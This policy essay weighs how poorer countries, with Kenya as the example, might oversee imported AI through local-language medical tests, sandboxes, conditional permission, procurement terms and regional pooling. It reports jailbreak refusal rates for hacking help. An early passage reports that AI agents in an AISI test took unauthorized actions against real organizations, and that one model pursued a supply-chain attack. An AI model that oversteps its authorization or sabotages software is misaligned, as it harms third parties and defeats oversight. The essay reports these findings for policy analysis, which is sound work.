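Suppose Kenya required prior approval for every frontier model and refused to approve GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker in another country could still use it against a Kenyan hospital, but the hospital's security staff could not use it to look for flaws in their systems. Kenya could punish attackers within its borders and require local firms to secure their own AI tools, but neither measure would affect which model an attacker abroad used.

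The developer's safeguards matter far more. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky, so an attacker who keeps trying may be caught. These protections cover Kenyan and American hospitals alike, at no extra cost to Kenya.

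Safeguards of this kind don't stop an attacker who runs a model privately. In 2026, AISI found that leading open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026, so at that pace an open model would match it between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that the measured gap may not predict whether open models can repeat the most recent jumps in ability. Even a year's lag would give a poorly defended ministry little time to prepare.

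Attacks may also start without a human attacker. During one of AISI's tests, AI agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI has since examined why one of the models, Mythos 5, pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others install). A clinic could receive the altered software in a routine update, and inspectors who checked its triage chatbot would have had no reason to examine that update.

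An importing country can't easily run tests like AISI's. AISI had a pre-release version of the model and could switch off its safeguards, which an ordinary customer can't do. Repeating the test in Nairobi would add little, because the results are public. Wiaterek and Perlo advise researchers in developing countries to concentrate on local problems instead, and suggest that regional bodies pool scientists and speak for their members on the gravest risks. Such a body could, for example, ask developers for early warning of new hacking abilities, and would be harder to ignore than one small ministry.

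Most of the immediate protection comes from more ordinary measures. The British agency says that good basic security would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Current attack software is also noisy, so it is easy to detect if someone is watching. A government could require hospitals, banks and its own ministries to install updates promptly, remove old accounts, keep backups that an intruder can't reach, and report break-ins. These duties would apply whether or not the organization uses AI.

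Such duties cost money too, and a clinic that can't afford an impact assessment may not be able to afford a security engineer. But the duties would make it safer to move paper records onto computers, a step most automation requires. Here a safety requirement probably does help adoption, by preventing the loss of records that useful AI tools depend on. Security staff at hospitals and banks would also need access to strong models to find weaknesses before attackers do.

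## Ways to lower the cost of oversight

Most of the cost of checking an AI tool comes from delay and from repeating work others have already done. A health ministry overseeing a triage chatbot can reduce both by using foreign test results, examining fewer tools, letting a tool start on a small scale, writing its requirements into contracts, or sharing the work with neighbouring countries.

### Accept foreign tests, then test what differs

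Zambia's regulator relied on foreign reviews of lenacapavir. A health ministry could likewise rely on foreign evaluations of an AI model and test only what is different in its own clinics. These evaluations come from government institutes such as AISI and from independent evaluators. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access much like an employee's. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators. The evaluators publish their findings, although both companies can remove some confidential details, and a ministry in Nairobi can read the reports for free.

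These reports tend to cover dangers that are the same everywhere, such as hacking ability. They don't show whether a chatbot gives correct advice about malaria in Swahili, which recent evidence suggests many models fail to do. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on most of a set of 1,000 medical questions in each of nine languages, checked by 23 physicians and medical experts. The five closed models scored 79 to 84 percent in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, at most 5.5 points below their scores in languages with more training data. No open or medically specialized model scored above 60 percent. Averaged over all 14 models, accuracy was 15 points lower in Swahili than in English and 29 points lower in Zulu.

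The test compared open models from 2024 and 2025 with closed models, several of them from 2026, so the gap is probably smaller for today's open models. Still, a start-up that switches to an open-weight model because a foreign provider has left may see a larger drop in quality in Zulu than in its English tests.

Smaller models can give harmful medical advice. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Gabriel, Olawuyi et al., 2026) tested six models on 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, in English and in Hausa, a language of northern Nigeria and the Sahel. In one question, a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether to stop a six-month treatment. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigeria's treatment guidelines. The five models small enough to run on a clinic's own computer gave harmful answers to 5 percent of the English questions. In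 Hausa the figure was 38 percent in the first scoring, and 25 percent after the researchers settled when to count an unintelligible answer as harmful. Models adapted for medicine did no better than the others.

The sixth, a frontier model, gave no harmful answers in either language, but this evidence is weaker than it sounds because the researchers excluded some of its answers when its service failed. Six models answering 24 questions each should produce 144 answers, and the researchers scored 128. If all 16 missing answers were the frontier model's, only eight of its answers were scored.

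*LSR* (2026) reports that models refused about 90 percent of harmful requests in English but only 35 to 55 percent in four West African languages. Counting only refusals can also make an incapable model look perfectly safe. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), one model refused all 500 harmful requests in Hausa, apparently because it could hardly write the language, and was unhelpful on 74 percent of harmless requests.

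Local laws and procedures also differ. The World Bank tested four frontier models on questions about 20 public services, such as taxation, in 166 countries. The models gave better answers for countries whose main official language is English, even after controlling for income.

A useful local test can be small. If a chatbot answers 5 percent of questions harmfully, 60 questions give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. If the rate is 1 percent, the same chance takes about 300 questions. Doctors or nurses who speak the language should write or correct the questions. When *HealMed*'s reviewers corrected machine translations, scores shifted by an average of 3.8 points in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, about as much as the best models' gap in scores between languages.

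Governments have begun to share such tests. Vij et al. (2026) describe a joint exercise in which government institutes and other participants from countries including Singapore, Britain and Kenya tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili, using more than 6,000 translated prompts.

Relying on foreign evaluations does not work when the evaluators tested a different version of the model, or when a local start-up has retrained it. It also requires someone to run the local test, but about 80 percent of the lower-income governments in the World Bank's survey have no means of evaluating their AI, or only basic ones such as counting users.

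### Fewer duties for low-risk uses and careful firms

Sorting AI systems by the decisions they make saves a regulator the most staff time. The first round of reviews under Kenya's rejected bill would have occupied 15 people for a year. If one system in five made decisions that could seriously hurt someone, and the regulator reviewed only those, three people could do the work in a year. The other systems would only have to tell users that they were dealing with software.

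A government could set a threshold by the number of people a tool affects instead of exempting small firms. A start-up would then avoid most of the paperwork at first, but not once 2,000 clinics were using its chatbot. Any such system is weakest at the boundary between tiers, because firms will describe a loan-scoring tool as bookkeeping if that puts it in a lower tier. Someone therefore has to check a sample of the descriptions.

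A safe harbour law rewards careful behaviour by protecting a firm from some penalties if it follows a recognized standard. The World Bank gives Texas and Colorado as examples, but the Texas protection is narrower than this suggests, and Colorado has repealed its version.

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* protects companies that discover their own violations, for example through a complaint or their own testing. Only companies that discover a violation through an internal review must also substantially comply with the generative AI profile of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology or another recognized framework. Any company gets 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue. The penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that can be fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that can't.

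The Texas law bans building or using AI with the intent to discriminate, and unequal results alone don't prove intent. A chatbot that accidentally gave worse advice in Hausa would probably be legal, so the safe harbour would do little to encourage testing in Hausa.

Colorado's 2024 law went further, with a duty of reasonable care, annual impact assessments and a defence for firms that managed their risks. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the governor signed a narrower replacement on 14 May 2026, with duties starting in January 2027. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* explains that the replacement removes the defences, and ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* adds that it also removes the duty of care and the assessments that supported the safe harbour. Lawmakers evidently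 found it easier to drop these duties than to keep them with an exemption.

The new Colorado law requires developers to give deployers documents on a system's intended uses, the kinds of data used to build it, its known weaknesses and how a person should review its output. This requirement would suit a country that imports AI systems. A similar rule in Kenya would settle the division of work that Kenya's bill left open, at least between the start-up and the clinic.

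A safe harbour costs a regulator little to run, but it fails when firms adopt a standard without following it. A ministry could reduce that risk by tying the protection to a result, such as passing the national Swahili test. It could also protect firms only from fines, so that a patient harmed by the chatbot could still claim compensation.

### Sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm applies, agrees on limits and a test plan with the regulator, runs its product for some months, and reports the results. The Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes for AI* (2025) counted 66 sandboxes for data, AI or other technology worldwide in January 2025, 31 of them national programmes aimed at AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* lists Kenya among the countries that have introduced an AI sandbox.

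*Regulatory sandboxes for AI in the Majority World* examines six sandboxes, in Brazil, Colombia, Mauritius, Mexico, Rwanda and Thailand. It argues that governments should judge a sandbox mainly by what officials learn, because sandboxes cannot reliably produce innovation. Colombia's data protection authority, for example, later issued the country's first official guidelines on data protection and AI, in 2024. But the comparison relies on public documents, and some of the sandboxes were still only planned, so it is better evidence of what governments hope to learn than of what they have learned. Studies of Britain's sandbox for financial technology disagree about whether it helped firms raise money.

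Regulatory sandboxes for financial technology have each cost between $25,000 and more than $1 million to operate, according to the World Bank. If ten firms take part, that is between $2,500 and more than $100,000 per firm. At the upper end, a poor country would do better to spend the money on inspectors.

Companies also have concerns about sandboxes. The Datasphere Initiative (2026) lists liability, confidentiality, intellectual property, slow reviews and too few chances to test in real conditions. If a firm has to wait a year to be admitted, the sandbox becomes another form of prior approval.

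The World Bank warns that where officials are passive, companies can shape the rules more than the government does. A start-up that has spent months explaining its chatbot to overworked officials will naturally propose standards that its own product meets. Officials can guard against this by publishing the test plan and results and by giving patients' groups and rival firms a say before basing a rule on a trial. They also need to set each trial's end date in advance, or a firm may operate under relaxed rules for years.

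### Permission with conditions

A sandbox sets out to answer a question about the rules. Conditional permission, modelled on the letter that let M-Pesa launch, simply lets one product start. For the triage chatbot, a two-page letter from the health ministry could

- name the clinics and the complaints that the chatbot may handle;
- require a nurse to confirm any advice not to see a doctor;
- require a monthly report, and notice before the start-up changes the underlying model;
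- let the ministry stop the chatbot within a day; and
- expire after a year unless the ministry renews it.

The reports need not take long, because the software can produce most of them. The World Bank recommends raising an alert when, for example, the share of patients that a tool flags changes sharply. It also suggests having people check a random sample of cases, which takes much more effort. At five minutes per conversation, a clinician would need 25 hours to check 300.

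Two governments have come close to this with AI. The Philippines restored access to Grok on conditions, and Kenya's health ministry approved the study of Penda's tool.

The conditions in a letter permitting a trial don't help if nobody reads the firm's reports. Letters also favour whoever applies first, as Kenya's phone companies complained, and each new application adds work. A ministry could instead publish one standard letter that any firm can sign and spend its staff time on the exceptions. This approach is unsuitable when a small trial can't contain the possible harm, such as a leak of every patient's records.

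### Conditions in government contracts

A government that runs most of a country's clinics can set safety requirements for the AI they buy without passing a law. According to World Bank figures, public purchasing is worth 15 to 22 percent of national output in many developing countries, compared with an average of 12.7 percent in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A supplier that refuses the requirements loses the sale, so the government doesn't need inspectors to enforce them before the contract starts.

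The World Bank recommends that governments require a test on local data, a description of how the developer built the model, and records that an auditor can check. It also wants contracts to let the buyer take its data and settings to another supplier, because a ministry that can't switch suppliers has little power to insist on repairs. Rwanda uses a procurement method that suits small firms. Its agencies describe a public problem instead of a product, and companies compete in stages and keep the rights to what they build.

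A pilot often determines which supplier a government uses before any of these conditions apply. A donor pays for a trial, clinics adapt their work to the product, and by the time the ministry writes a contract, only one supplier is realistic. The World Bank therefore advises applying purchasing rules to pilots. It also warns that some trade agreements stop governments from demanding access to a company's source code, and suggests that negotiators exempt public purchases from those restrictions.

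Conditions that governments attach to AI purchases don't cover private clinics, loan apps or the chatbot on a nurse's own phone, and corruption in procurement can make them ineffective. Low-income countries also buy so little AI for government offices that few suppliers would redesign a product for one of them. To attract suppliers, several governments could jointly promise to buy tools that meet a common standard, much as Gavi pools poor countries' demand for vaccines.

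### Regional pooling

Neighbouring countries often need the same test because they share a language. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda all use Swahili, and Hausa speakers live on both sides of the border between Nigeria and Niger. If a good Swahili medical test cost $60,000 to write and run, three health ministries could share it for $20,000 each. They should keep some questions secret, because a developer could train a model on published ones. A shared file would also make small markets more attractive to foreign providers.

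The institutions for this are mostly forums. Smart Africa, an alliance of 42 countries with partners such as the African Union, has set up an advisory Africa AI Council. In April 2025, 49 African countries and the African Union endorsed a non-binding declaration in Kigali that calls for safeguards on AI. The Council could measure safety in local languages, which Wiaterek and Perlo recommend to researchers in developing countries.

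For health chatbots, the African Medicines Agency and East Africa's joint drug reviewers are further ahead on regional review. But national approval takes months after a joint recommendation, and an AI provider might replace its model in that time. A regional chatbot review would therefore need a rule that a country accepts the result unless it objects within, say, 30 days.

### One chatbot under three systems

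Some invented figures can help compare three ways to oversee the triage chatbot. The chatbot would serve 2,000 clinics and bring $2 million of benefits a year. Of every 100 such tools, ten have a serious fault that does $30 million of damage if nobody finds it. Three of the ten faults are in the foreign model, and seven appear only in local use, for instance when the chatbot is used in Hausa.

- **Full national approval.** The ministry repeats the foreign tests and runs a local one, which takes a year. It finds four in five of the model's faults but only three in five of the local ones, because a test before launch can't show how nurses will use the tool.
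- **Reliance with a local test.** The ministry reads the foreign results and runs the same local test, which takes three months. It finds three in five faults of either kind, since the foreign evaluators may have tested another version.
- **Conditional permission.** The ministry takes a month to issue a letter, and 200 clinics use the chatbot for six months before the rest may. Use exposes four in five faults of either kind, and those faults do at most a tenth of the national damage in the meantime.

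| | Full national approval | Reliance with a local test | Conditional permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 12 months | 3 months | 1 month for 200 clinics, 7 for the others |
| Benefits lost by waiting | $2.0 million | $0.5 million | $1.1 million |
| Start-up's paperwork, per clinic | $100 | $25 | $20, plus $36 of staff time in the first 200 |
| Paperwork and supervision, national total | $0.3 million | $0.1 million | $0.15 million |
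| Faulty tools caught, out of ten | 6.6 | 6 | 8 |
| Expected harm that remains | $1.0 million | $1.2 million | $0.8 million |
| Total cost | $3.3 million | $1.8 million | $2.1 million |

With no oversight, the expected harm would be $3 million, so full approval leaves the country slightly worse off than doing nothing. Full approval catches on average 0.6 more faulty tools than reliance does, but that does not justify nine more months of waiting.

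Relying on foreign results costs least here only because the ministry also runs a local test. Without that test, it would catch 1.8 faulty tools out of ten, and the expected harm would be about $2.5 million instead of $1.2 million.

Conditional permission becomes the cheapest option once an undetected fault would cause more than about $51 million in damage, provided that a trial can contain the fault. If a tool's faults could spread beyond the trial clinics, the ministry would have to find them before launch, and a slower review might be worth the wait.

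Clinics would notice the difference most if the start-up were small. With 200 customers instead of 2,000, and the expense spread over five years, its paperwork would cost each clinic $200 a year under full approval, $50 under reliance and $40 under conditional permission. The rural clinic in the earlier example was only $100 a year better off with the chatbot, so it would give the chatbot up under full approval and keep it under either of the other systems.
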